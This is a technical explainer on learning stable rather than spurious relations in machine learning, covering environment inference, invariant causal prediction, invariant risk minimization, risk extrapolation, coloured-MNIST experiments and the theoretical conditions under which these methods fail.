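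Researchers also disagree about whether causal questions need their own mathematics. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues, against Pearl, that ordinary probability notation can express and answer them. Even if that is right, the digits would still be ambiguous, because whoever writes down the probabilities must decide what repainting a digit would change. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those needed to analyze associations.

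Observational data can answer causal questions under suitable assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't rule this out. For example, we might assume that Z affects both X and Y, that X may affect Y, and that X and Y have no other common causes. The effect of setting X is then the sum of P(Y|X,Z)P(Z) over the values of Z, which we can estimate from ordinary records. But Pearl notes that no data on these three variables could confirm or refute this assumption.

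Another common approach is to assume that independences in the data reflect missing arrows in the causal graph, which often reveals part of the graph. This wouldn't help with the digits, because both processes produce the same pattern, in which shape and colour are independent among pictures with the same label.

A learner can also find the right solution by luck, because every training method is biased towards some solutions and that bias may happen to fit the world, as it did for ordinary training on MCOLOR. The theorems therefore leave open whether predictive training could in practice lead a learner to a causal model. Lin and colleagues suggest that such biases explain why earlier methods worked without environment labels, and they ask researchers to state their methods' biases openly.

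### Inferring the environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced EIIL, which depends on a preference of this kind. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ordinary training.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the training examples into two groups, so that the same output from the model goes with label frequencies that differ as much as possible between the groups.
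3. Treat the groups as environments and train a new model with a method such as IRM.

The pooled digits show why the reference model matters. If it uses only colour, the second step puts the pictures whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in another. Colour is then right for 100% of the first group and 0% of the second, while shape is right for 75% of each (0.6375/0.85 and 0.1125/0.15). Shape looks stable across the groups, so the new model keeps it and drops colour.

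If the reference model uses only shape, the groups separate by shape instead. Colour then predicts the label correctly for 85% of each group, so the new model keeps colour. In this example, EIIL keeps whichever feature the reference model ignored. Ordinary training learns mainly colour on both image datasets, so EIIL keeps shape on both. This is correct for coloured MNIST but wrong for MCOLOR.

EIIL can work well when the reference model relies on the spurious feature. In their own test on coloured MNIST, Creager and colleagues report 68.4% accuracy for EIIL, against 65.5% for IRM with the original environments, although the margins of error overlap. On the bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%. Reference models that hadn't finished training worked better there, and Creager and colleagues suspect this is because models learn the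 background early in training. On a dataset of toxic online comments, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, but they tuned all the methods in that test using worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

Creager and colleagues also varied the share of flipped labels in coloured MNIST. Colour matches the label in 85% of the training pictures, so shape predicts the label better when fewer than 15% of the labels are flipped. When fewer than about 10% were flipped, ordinary training learned shape and did well, while EIIL failed. When more than 20% were flipped, EIIL did at least as well as IRM. When they replaced the trained reference model with a hand-coded one that used only colour, EIIL worked well at every noise level.

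A second spurious feature causes a different problem. Suppose the digits also carry a watermark that predicts the label less well than colour does and is independent of colour among pictures with the same label. Splitting the pictures by colour leaves the watermark equally accurate in both groups, so it looks as stable as shape. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, prove that in this case the best classifier under the invariance objective still depends on the weaker spurious feature. They propose a different way to form the groups, which did better than EIIL in their experiments, but their guarantee still assumes an ideal reference model that captures the spurious correlations.

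### What information can break the tie

Environment labels let us separate the data into the columns of the first table again. If shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, while colour is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, colour is the unstable feature. But this comparison can only identify a relation as unstable if it varied between the training environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that recovering the stable features is statistically impossible when the environments differ too little.

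Interventions test the relation directly. If we colour the digits at random before they get their labels, colour will match the label half the time if shape is stable and 85% of the time if colour is stable. The colouring has to come first, because repainting pictures that already have labels would break the correlation in both cases. A randomized drug trial works the same way, but we often can't set features such as a patient's age at will.

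Group labels record the suspected spurious feature for each example. A method called group DRO uses them to minimize the learner's loss on the worst group. On the bird pictures, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%, higher than EIIL's. But someone has to decide which feature to record. Grouping coloured MNIST by shape and label would push the learner towards colour, because the learner would have to do well on pictures whose shape is misleading.

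Auxiliary variables, such as the time or place of a measurement, can stand in for missing environment labels. ZIN, a method by Lin and colleagues, uses only the auxiliary variable to divide the data so that the current model's features look as unstable as possible, and trains the model to avoid such features. This works under two main conditions. Once the stable features are known, the auxiliary variable must add no information about the label. And for every spurious feature, some division based on the variable must produce groups in which that feature relates differently to the label.

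In a simulation, the spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second. ZIN, given only the time of each example, scored 85.4% in the worst of four test environments, while IRM, given the true environments, scored 85.5%. Ordinary training scored 57.3% and EIIL scored 16.8%.

The choice of variable matters in real data too. On celebrity photographs where smiling correlated with gender, ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one auxiliary annotation, no better than ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. When it predicted land cover in Africa after training on satellite data from elsewhere, it scored 66.1% using location and 62.5% using climate. Lin and colleagues say climate did worse because it contains information about land cover itself, which violates the first condition. A direct cause or direct effect of the label is unsuitable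 for the same reason, so choosing a suitable variable takes some causal knowledge.

Prior knowledge can sometimes show which correlation is accidental. Someone who knows that annotators label digits by their shape can reject colour without comparing any environments. A radiologist can similarly dismiss the metal marker on an X-ray. But this only rules out features the radiologist has thought of, and the image contains many other traces of the hospital it came from.

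## How do invariance-based methods look for stable relations?

Once we know which environment each training example came from, we can compare how a feature relates to the label across environments. Cho illustrates the principle with photographs of birds in a forest. The birds are usually sitting on branches, so a branch near the bottom of the picture predicts a bird. That rule fails indoors, where caged birds sit on an artificial beam or on the ground, but the bird's appearance still predicts the label. Under this principle, a correlation is causal if it holds when the environment changes and spurious if it doesn't. This is a loose use of "causal", since effects of the label, such as X2, can also stay correlated with it through some changes.

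Invariant causal prediction, invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation all use this principle, but they compare different quantities across environments. They can therefore rely on different inputs, even with the same data.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of causal models. If interventions change other variables but leave the label's own equation alone, the distribution of the label given all its causal parents stays the same. They assume that in every environment

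Y = μ + γ·X_S* + ε.

Here S* is the set of causal parents, X_S* their values, γ their weights and μ a constant. The noise ε is independent of the parents and has the same distribution in every environment. The inputs may change in any way between environments, and we don't need to know which ones changed.

The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, fit a linear regression of the label on that subset, using the pooled data.
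2. Compare the regression's errors, called residuals, in each environment with those in the other environments. Reject the subset if their means or variances differ by more than chance would explain at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Return the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

This is the faster of two versions. The other fits a regression to all environments but one and tests its predictions on the one left out.

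The linear example, in which Y = X1 + N and X2 = Y + M, shows what the tests compare. Each cell below gives the best weights in one environment and the variance of the residuals:

| Inputs used | X1 and N have variance 10 | X1 raised to 100 | X1 and N have variance 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | residual 20 | residual 110 | residual 40 |
| X1 | weight 1, residual 10 | weight 1, residual 10 | weight 1, residual 20 |
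| X2 | weight 0.952, residual 0.952 | weight 0.991, residual 0.991 | weight 0.976, residual 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | weights 0.091 and 0.909, residual 0.909 | weights 0.091 and 0.909, residual 0.909 | weights 0.048 and 0.952, residual 0.952 |

Suppose the first two columns are the training environments. With enough data, only {X1} and {X1, X2} pass, and their intersection, {X1}, is the true set of causes. The method drops X2 even though using both inputs gives one eleventh of the error of X1 alone in both environments, because it is designed to find causes rather than the best stable predictor.

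### The coverage guarantee

Peters and colleagues prove that the returned set Ŝ satisfies

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

At a level of 5%, the probability of returning any input that isn't a cause is at most 5%. This is because the true set S* fails its test with probability at most α, and whenever it passes, the intersection of the passing sets can't contain anything outside S*.

Other subsets that pass by mistake can only make the answer smaller. In a small sample, for instance, the test may miss the slight difference between the first two columns for X2. Then {X2} passes too, and since it shares no variables with {X1}, the method returns the empty set, which is uninformative but not false.

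The guarantee can hold even if the method finds no causes. With a single environment, the empty subset passes the invariance test because there is no other environment to compare, so the method returns nothing. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, say that the method easily returns the empty set when there are too few interventions. In linear models with normal noise, a separate intervention on each input is enough to identify all the causes. For some causal graphs, a single intervention on the right cause is almost always enough, whereas an intervention on an effect of the label only rules out that effect.

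Researchers can also create environments by splitting one dataset according to a variable that the label doesn't influence, such as one recorded before the label. The guarantee still holds, though the split may not reveal much. Splitting by an effect of the label can invalidate the guarantee, because it can change the relation between the label and its causes.

Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments, which switch off genes one at a time. The activity of one gene varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the empty subset failed. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only that gene passed.

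### When the noise in the label changes

Arjovsky and colleagues use the first and third columns as the training environments. X1 has weight 1 in both, but its residual variance doubles from 10 to 20, so {X1} fails. With enough data, every other subset also fails, so the method has no subsets to intersect.

The result can be worse with a moderate amount of data, such as a few hundred examples per environment. The test will then usually detect that the residual variance has doubled for the empty subset and for {X1}, but miss the much smaller differences for {X2} and {X1, X2}. The method then returns {X2}, which is an effect of the label. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the label's noise has the same distribution in every environment.

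Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that matching residuals is unsuitable here. They want to allow changes in noise because these are common in real problems and don't affect the best prediction from the causes. With more noise, the best prediction from X1 is still X1, but its errors are larger.

### The cost of searching subsets

With p inputs there are 2^p subsets, which is 1,024 for 10 inputs and about a billion for 30. A search can end early if the empty subset passes or if the subsets accepted so far have no input in common, because the answer must then be empty. But a search that ends with a non-empty answer has to go through all the subsets.

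Peters and colleagues suggest two ways to test fewer subsets. One is to assume that the label has at most s causes, which reduces the number of subsets to roughly p^s. The other is to keep only the inputs that an ordinary sparse regression selects from the pooled data. If this selection keeps all the causes with probability at least 1 − α, the overall guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2α.

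A much faster general method probably doesn't exist. Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether two environments share any linear invariant predictor other than zero. No known algorithm solves such problems in time polynomial in the number of inputs, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem remains NP-hard even when the exact variances and covariances are known and the environments differ enough to identify the invariant predictor, so more data wouldn't remove the difficulty. Ordinary least squares, by comparison, only requires solving a system of linear equations.

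This result concerns the worst case, and real datasets may be easier. Gu and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation and adds a penalty to the pooled regression. An input's weight is penalized more heavily if including that input can make the best predictions differ more between environments. As the overall strength of the penalty increases, the solution moves gradually from the pooled regression towards the causal one. Reaching the causal solution with little computation, however, requires further assumptions about how the variables are related.

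### Invariant risk minimization

Searching subsets makes little sense for images, because no single pixel means "cow" in every picture. Invariant risk minimization therefore learns the features and compares how best to use them in each environment. The objective of Arjovsky and colleagues uses four symbols:

- e is one of the training environments.
- Φ is a function that turns an input into features.
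- w is a function that turns those features into a prediction, so that w∘Φ is the whole model.
- Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, also called the risk.

The problem is then to choose Φ and w so as to

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ),

subject to the condition that, in every environment e, no other function w̄ gives a lower risk Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) with the same features.

The optimization has two levels. The outer level minimizes the total risk, and the inner level requires w to be the best classifier on the features Φ in each environment separately. A Φ that encodes only the background of the cow pictures fails this requirement, because the best classifier on the background differs between the two countries.

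For squared error and the usual classification loss, the condition means that the average label given the features is the same wherever those features occur. It doesn't require equal residual variances, so X1 qualifies even when the noise in Y changes.

### From two levels to a penalty

Solving this problem directly would require finding the best w̄ for each environment every time Φ changed. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. The first penalty they consider is the squared distance between w and the best weights in each environment.

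Suppose the features are X1 and c times X2, and w gives them weights 1 and 0. If c is exactly 0, w matches the best weights, so the distance between them is 0. If c is 0.01, least squares in the first environment gives the second feature a weight of about 91 to undo the shrinking. The squared distance jumps to more than 8,000, so it doesn't usefully guide gradient descent towards c = 0.

The slope of the risk with respect to w changes smoothly instead. But a training algorithm could still cheat by making the features smaller and w larger, which reduces this penalty without changing any prediction. The practical version therefore fixes w at the number 1 and lets Φ produce the prediction itself. It minimizes

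Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

w·Φ is the prediction multiplied by the number w. The gradient ∇w is the rate at which the risk changes as w moves away from 1, and the double bars with the exponent square its size. A nonzero gradient means that scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the risk in that environment. The setting λ ≥ 0 determines how much the penalty counts. With λ = 0, the penalty disappears and the method is ordinary training with equal weight on each environment.

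For squared error, the gradient is 2E[Φ(Φ − Y)], twice the average product of the prediction and its error.

### The penalty in the linear example

If the prediction is X1, its error is −N, which is independent of X1. The gradient used in the penalty is therefore 0 in both environments, whose variances are 10 and 20. The risks are also 10 and 20, for a total of 30.

If the prediction uses only X2, the pooled data determine its weight. X2 has variance 21 in the first environment and 41 in the second, and its covariance with Y is 20 and 40. The pooled weight is (20 + 40)/(21 + 41) = 30/31, or about 0.968. This is a little too high for the first environment, where the best weight is 0.952, and a little too low for the second, where it is 0.976. The two gradients are

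2 × (30/31) × (21 × 30/31 − 20) ≈ 0.62 and 2 × (30/31) × (41 × 30/31 − 40) ≈ −0.62.

Squaring and adding them gives a penalty of about 0.78. The risks are 0.957 and 0.978, for a total of about 1.94.

The full objective is 30 for X1 and 1.94 + 0.78λ for X2, so X1 has the lower objective only if λ is greater than about 36. If λ is smaller, the model uses X2, which is an effect of the label, because X2 predicts much better in training.

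However, IRM can also mix the two inputs, and a mixture is harder to beat:

| Prediction | Total risk | Penalty | X1 alone is better when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 30 | 0 | – |
| (30/31)·X2 | 1.94 | 0.78 | 36 |
| X1/16 + 15·X2/16 (pooled least squares) | 1.88 | 0.69 | 41 |
| 0.98·X1 + 0.1·X2 | 24.5 | 0.018 | about 300 |
| Always zero | 60 | 0 | 0 |

A small weight on X2 is still worthwhile at any finite λ, because it reduces the risk noticeably and adds very little to the penalty. The value of 36 therefore applies only to the comparison between the first two rows, and the weight on X2 shrinks gradually as λ grows beyond it.

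In the limit, the penalty does single out X1. For a prediction aX1 + bX2 and an environment where X1 and N both have variance v, half the gradient is

v·[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b².

This can be zero at both v = 10 and v = 20 only if the expression in square brackets and b² are both zero, which means b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. With a = 0, the model always predicts zero and has twice the total risk it has with a = 1, so minimizing the objective gives X1 a weight of 1.

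Two environments are enough here, but the general theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more. For a linear model with d inputs and a representation of rank r (roughly, r independent features), the theorem requires more than d − r + d/r environments that differ in sufficiently independent ways. With ten inputs, it requires more than 19 environments for one feature and more than 7 for five features. Arjovsky and colleagues did not manage to prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

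### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare the risks themselves, which are a simpler quantity. They reason that a shift between training environments may continue further in the same direction at deployment. If a model has a risk of 1 in one environment and 2 in another, its risk on any mixture of the two is at most 2, but the same shift taken one step further would raise its risk to 3. If the two risks were equal, extending the shift in this way would leave the risk unchanged.

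The practical version, V-REx, minimizes

Σₑ Rₑ + β·Var(R₁, …, Rₘ),

where m is the number of training environments, Var is the variance of their risks, and β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0, only the total risk matters, as in ordinary training. A large β can make the model do worse in its best environment to bring the risks closer together.

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks across training environments can identify the causal equation in a linear model, provided that the environments set each input to three different fixed values. If a predictor has a wrong weight on an input, equal risks give a quadratic equation in that input's value. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so the risks cannot be equal at all three values.

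The theorem also requires the label's noise to stay the same, and this matters in the linear example. With the same a, b and v as before, the risk is

v·[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²] + b².

The risks at v = 10 and v = 20 are equal only if a = 0 and b = 1, which makes the prediction X2 itself. Predicting with X2 has a risk of 1 in both environments, while predicting with X1 has risks of 10 and 20. Raising β therefore pushes V-REx towards X2, the effect of the label, while raising λ pushes IRM towards X1, the cause. If X2 later changes sign as in the original example, predicting with X2 has a mean squared error of 81, compared with 10 for X1.

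Krueger and colleagues report the same weakness in simulations based on the IRM paper's linear tasks. In one task where the label's noise varied, the average squared error in the weights on non-causal inputs was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM. V-REx did well when the noise in the effects varied instead. In our example, if only the variance of M changes, the risks are equal only when b = 0, and the best predictor with b = 0 is X1.

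Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) argue in *Risk Variance Penalization* that the particular penalty used in V-REx lacked theoretical support. They propose a slightly different penalty and give a theoretical account of how to choose its strength.

### The coloured-digit experiment

Coloured MNIST, the main test of IRM in the original work, uses images instead of ready-made variables. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from handwritten digits as follows:

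1. Give digits 0–4 a preliminary label of 0, and digits 5–9 a preliminary label of 1.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. A perfect reader of digits can then be right only 75% of the time.
3. Set a colour code equal to the final label, then flip it with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

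Colour is the better predictor in both training environments, so a learner has to give up training accuracy to ignore it.

They trained small neural networks ten times with each method. The table gives the mean accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation:

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
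| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The ordinary network did far worse than random guessing on the test images, as we would expect from a model that mostly follows colour. Its training accuracy is slightly above the 85% achievable from colour alone, so it must also have memorized some of the training images. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than the ordinary network's in training and about 50 points higher in the test environment.

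The network that was given only grey images, and so could not use colour, scored about 6 points higher than IRM in the test. IRM therefore removed most of the reliance on colour but still lost some accuracy because of it. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that the same network output corresponded to slightly different label frequencies in different environments, especially for extreme outputs. They suspect that extreme outputs were too rare to estimate these differences well.

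V-REx can solve this task because the label noise is the same in both environments. If we use error rates as the risks, a rule that follows colour has risks of 0.20 and 0.10, while a rule that follows shape has 0.25 in both. The colour rule has a lower total risk (0.30 against 0.50) but a higher variance (0.0025 against 0), so the shape rule has the lower penalised risk once β exceeds 0.20/0.0025 = 80. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the IRM penalty with theirs and kept the other settings, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment. This isn't a clear improvement on IRM, given the spread between runs, and they note that some results in their comparison came from tuning on the test set.

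The timing of the penalty also matters. Krueger and colleagues got the best results by training with a small penalty for about 100 passes through the data and then increasing it sharply. If the increase came too early, the network had not learned any useful features and drifted towards making the same prediction for every image. If it came too late, the network had started to memorize the training images. A network that has memorized them all has almost no loss in any environment, so both penalties are close to zero even though the network still relies on colour. They suggest increasing the penalty when accuracy on held-out training data starts to fall behind training accuracy, but they derived this rule from coloured MNIST and had not tested it on another task.

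### What the methods assume

Like any method that compares environments, all three can rule out a spurious relation only if it varies between the training environments. If colour agreed with the label in 85% of the images in both environments, IRM and V-REx would even favour colour over shape, because colour would give a lower loss.

All three methods also need the stable relation to stay the same across environments, but what must stay the same differs by method. Invariant causal prediction requires the label to have the same distribution given its causes, including the same noise. IRM requires the average label given the features to stay the same. V-REx requires a stable predictor to have the same risk in every environment, which can fail just because one environment contains harder examples.

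Real labels can violate even the weakest of these conditions. In the pneumonia data, Mount Sinai's labels also counted possible cases as positive, so X-rays with the same signs of disease could be labeled positive more often there than at another hospital. An invariance-based method that treats the hospitals as environments may then discard real signs of pneumonia along with features that identify the hospital, because neither has a stable relation to the recorded label.

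## Under what conditions do invariance-based methods fail?

A spurious feature can look stable in every training environment by coincidence, and a model that can combine many features finds such coincidences more easily. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments are needed to rule out such coincidences in a simple model of classification.

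### Too few environments

In this model, the label is +1 or −1, and each feature is the label multiplied by a strength, plus normally distributed noise. The stable features have the same strengths in every environment, while the strengths of the spurious features vary. The learner has unlimited data from each environment.

Suppose there is one stable feature with strength 1 and two spurious features, all with noise of variance 1. The spurious features have strengths 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. Each of them is clearly unstable, but their sum has strength 3 and noise variance 2 in both environments. If the two labels are equally common, the best rules on these features have the following accuracies:

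| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy if the spurious strengths become −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 98% | 2% |
| Both | 99% | 7% |

IRM picks the last row, because it satisfies the constraint and has the lowest training error. A better penalty wouldn't help. The label, the stable feature and the sum have the same joint distribution in both environments, so comparing the environments can't show that the sum is spurious. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and similar objectives.

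A third environment with strengths 2 and 2 would expose the sum, which would then have strength 4. The general theorem compares the number of environments, E, with the number of spurious dimensions, d_e:

- If E > d_e, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint and has a nonzero classifier uses only stable features, apart from degenerate cases.
- If E ≤ d_e and the environments' lists of spurious strengths are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor.

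The proof of the second part generalizes the sum. In this model, the best weight for a single feature is twice its strength divided by its noise variance. The proof therefore looks for a combination p of the spurious features for which this ratio is the same everywhere:

p·μₑ = μ̃·σₑ² in every environment e.

Here μₑ is the vector of spurious strengths in environment e, σₑ² is their noise variance, and μ̃ is a constant. This gives E equations in d_e unknowns, which have a solution as long as E ≤ d_e and the vectors μₑ are linearly independent.

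A model can even drop all the stable features, as in the second row of the table, and still satisfy the constraint with lower error than the best invariant predictor. This happens when the combined spurious feature is clearer than the stable ones. In small numerical examples, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that this remained possible until the number of environments was roughly the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of stable ones.

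The theorem also requires fewer environments than the earlier one by Arjovsky and colleagues. With five stable and five spurious dimensions, six environments are enough, whereas the earlier theorem requires more than seven. But photographs and X-rays probably have far more than five spurious dimensions, and few datasets come from hundreds of hospitals.

### Nonlinear models

With nonlinear models, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features when an input's spurious features fall inside a ball around the typical values for any training environment. Otherwise it uses all the features, as an ordinarily trained predictor would.

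In high dimensions, such balls can contain nearly all the training data and still leave most of the space uncovered. The share of training examples outside them is at most exp(−d_e(ε − 1)²/8), where ε is between 1 and 2 and sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and ε = 1.5, this bound is less than one in thirty trillion. The predictor therefore looks invariant on any realistic training set, and its IRM penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the spurious features also reverse strongly enough there, the error rate can exceed 97%.

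This existence proof doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a patchwork. I see no obvious reason for a network to change its rule exactly where the training data end. But the IRM objective alone can't rule this out, so any guarantee requires further assumptions about the model or the data.

### The gap between IRM and its penalty

These failures would remain even if we could solve IRM's original two-level problem exactly. The practical penalty adds another failure, because it checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help, while the ideal objective requires that the same output correspond to the same average label in every environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that this difference matters even in very simple problems and can make IRM generalize worse than ordinary training.

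Two binary signals are enough to see why. The stable signal matches the label in 90% of examples everywhere. The spurious signal matches it in 80% of examples in the first training environment, 75% in the second and 10% at deployment. The label and both signals are +1 or −1, and given the label, the signals are independent. The predictions below are for examples where the stable signal is +1, and the errors are mean squared errors:

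| Predictor | Prediction if signals agree | Prediction if they disagree | Error in training | Error at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.311 | 0.607 |
| Practical IRM, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.318 | 0.765 |
| Stable signal only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.360 | 0.360 |

In the first environment, the average label is 0.95 when both signals are +1 and 0.38 when only the stable signal is. The predictor in the second row is therefore slightly too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second. These errors cancel when we test whether rescaling all the predictions would help, so the penalty is zero. They cancel however often the spurious signal matches the label, so the penalty can't rule out this predictor no matter how many such environments we add.

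The ideal objective does reject this predictor, because an output of 0.29 goes with an average label of 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second. V-REx would also reject it with a large enough β, because the predictor's errors differ between the two environments (0.302 and 0.335).

In this squared-error example, the problem disappears once the stable signal is wrong more than about 15% of the time. Coloured MNIST, where shape is wrong 25% of the time, may therefore be a favourable test for the practical penalty. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports results on two versions of coloured MNIST, one with much more predictable labels. On that version, practical IRM had a loss of 0.17 in training and 0.47 in the test. An oracle model had 0.22 and 0.24, so IRM was probably still using colour, although its test loss was lower than that of ordinary training (0.73).

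With a different optimization procedure, IRM had a loss of 0.69 in training and test on both versions. A model gets this loss by assigning each class a probability of 0.5 for every image. This prediction is invariant but useless, like always guessing zero in the linear example.

### When ordinary training does equally well

Whether IRM has an advantage over ordinary training depends on the kind of shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared how many examples each needs to come close to the best predictor for unseen environments.

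Under covariate shift, both methods approach the same correct predictor if the set of candidate models includes the true relation and every environment covers all possible inputs. They also need about as much data. Ahuja and colleagues assume a finite number of candidate models, |H|, and ask for an average loss within ν of the best with probability 1 − δ. Ordinary training is sure to achieve this with

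(8L²/ν²)·ln(2|H|/δ)

examples, where L is the largest possible loss. For IRM, the 2 becomes a 4, and there is a separate minimum that doesn't depend on the number of models. With a million models, L = 1, ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 14,000 examples for ordinary training and 14,600 for IRM.

The two methods part ways when some inputs are effects of the label or share an unobserved cause with it. Ordinary training then converges on the wrong predictor, as it did in the linear example. IRM comes within a distance √ε of the right weights if it has at least

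(16L′⁴/ε²)·ln(2|H|/δ)

examples, where L′ limits the gradient used in the penalty. Precision is expensive under this bound, since halving the distance takes sixteen times as many examples.

The guarantee for IRM covers linear and polynomial relations and requires sufficiently varied environments. For a polynomial of degree p in n inputs, the number of environments must grow in proportion to nᵖ, so a quadratic relation with ten inputs could require on the order of a hundred. The guarantee also excludes models whose weights are all close to zero, since these would satisfy the penalty without predicting anything.

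Ahuja and colleagues compared IRM with ordinary training on four versions of coloured MNIST, using 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. For the covariate-shift version, they coloured digits at random and then kept some combinations of digit and colour more often than others. Neither method was clearly better on this version. IRM did better on the other three, in which colour depended on the label, on an unobserved common cause, or on a mixture of both. But when colour depended only on the common cause, IRM still got 45% of the test images wrong, compared with about 70% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing.

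They also point out that many datasets of human-labelled images may contain no anticausal features. If so, IRM has no advantage on them with unlimited data.

### When the causes themselves are unstable

IRM can also remove too much. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, consider a label with two causes, one of which changes direction between environments:

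Y = X1 + c·X2 + noise, where c is 1 in some environments and −1 in others.

A third input, X3, is an effect of the label. IRM discards X3, as intended, but it also discards X2. If X1, X2 and the noise all have variance 10, predicting from X1 alone gives a mean squared error of 20, while a model given the sign of c would have an error of 10. The same can happen in language when a phrase has different connotations in different communities.

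Choraria and colleagues propose dividing the training environments into groups with the same c and applying IRM within each group, where X2 is stable. The number of possible groupings grows exponentially with the number of environments, so this is practical only if other information, such as the community or the year, suggests a good grouping. They acknowledge that ordinary training would probably beat both versions of IRM in their simplified analysis, where all the inputs are causes.

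### Different environments or more environments

Counting environments can be misleading. In the first example, we could add a hundred environments whose two spurious strengths add up to 3, and the sum would look stable in all of them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (ICML 2026) therefore measures how much the environments differ.

Its diversity measure, γ, compares examples with the same stable features x. For each spurious feature j, let Δⱼ(x) be the gap between its highest and lowest average across environments. Then

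γ = √E[maxⱼ Δⱼ(x)²],

where the expectation is over the values of the stable features. If the environments merely shift the averages of the spurious features, γ is the largest such shift between any two environments.

For a linear model with normal noise, the paper derives a critical number of examples per environment. With d dimensions in total, of which k are stable, it is proportional to

k(d − k)/(E·γ²).

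No method can reliably recover the stable features with fewer than half this number, but with more than twice as many, the error shrinks as the data grow. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each one, so the total stays the same. Doubling γ reduces the total to a quarter.

The formula requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, which γ doesn't measure. The two environments in the first example differ a lot in each spurious feature but not in the sum of the features. To measure directional diversity, the paper takes the difference between each pair of environments and combines these differences in a matrix. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue measures how much the environments vary in the direction where they vary least. For strengths of (2, 1) and (1, 2), it is 0. Adding a third environment with strengths (2, 2) raises it to 1, while adding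 one with (1.6, 1.5) raises it only to about 0.01. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to this eigenvalue, so we would need about a hundred times as many with the (1.6, 1.5) environment as with the (2, 2) one.

Covering every direction takes at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, the same number as in the theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues. Fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler, more structured way.

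In simulations with 20 features, 4 of them stable, the share of stable features correctly identified rose from 20%, the level expected by chance, to 100% as diversity (γ) increased from 0.1 to 0.6. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%.

The paper also reports out-of-distribution accuracy on coloured MNIST with a moderate difference between the training environments (γ = 0.4):

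| Method | 500 training examples | 2,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Training that suppresses colour information | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| Oracle on grey images | 82.0% | 93.0% |

The gap between IRM and the oracle fell from 10 points to 2, but IRM's lead over ordinary training also fell, from 3 points to 1. These figures aren't comparable with those from the original experiment, where flipped labels limited even a perfect digit classifier to 75%. The oracle also had an easier task, since it never had to learn that colour was unreliable.

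### A computational barrier

Stable features may be impractical to find even with sufficiently diverse environments and enough data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* constructs problems where an exhaustive search can recover the stable direction from a number of examples polynomial in the problem size, but, under a certain assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can.

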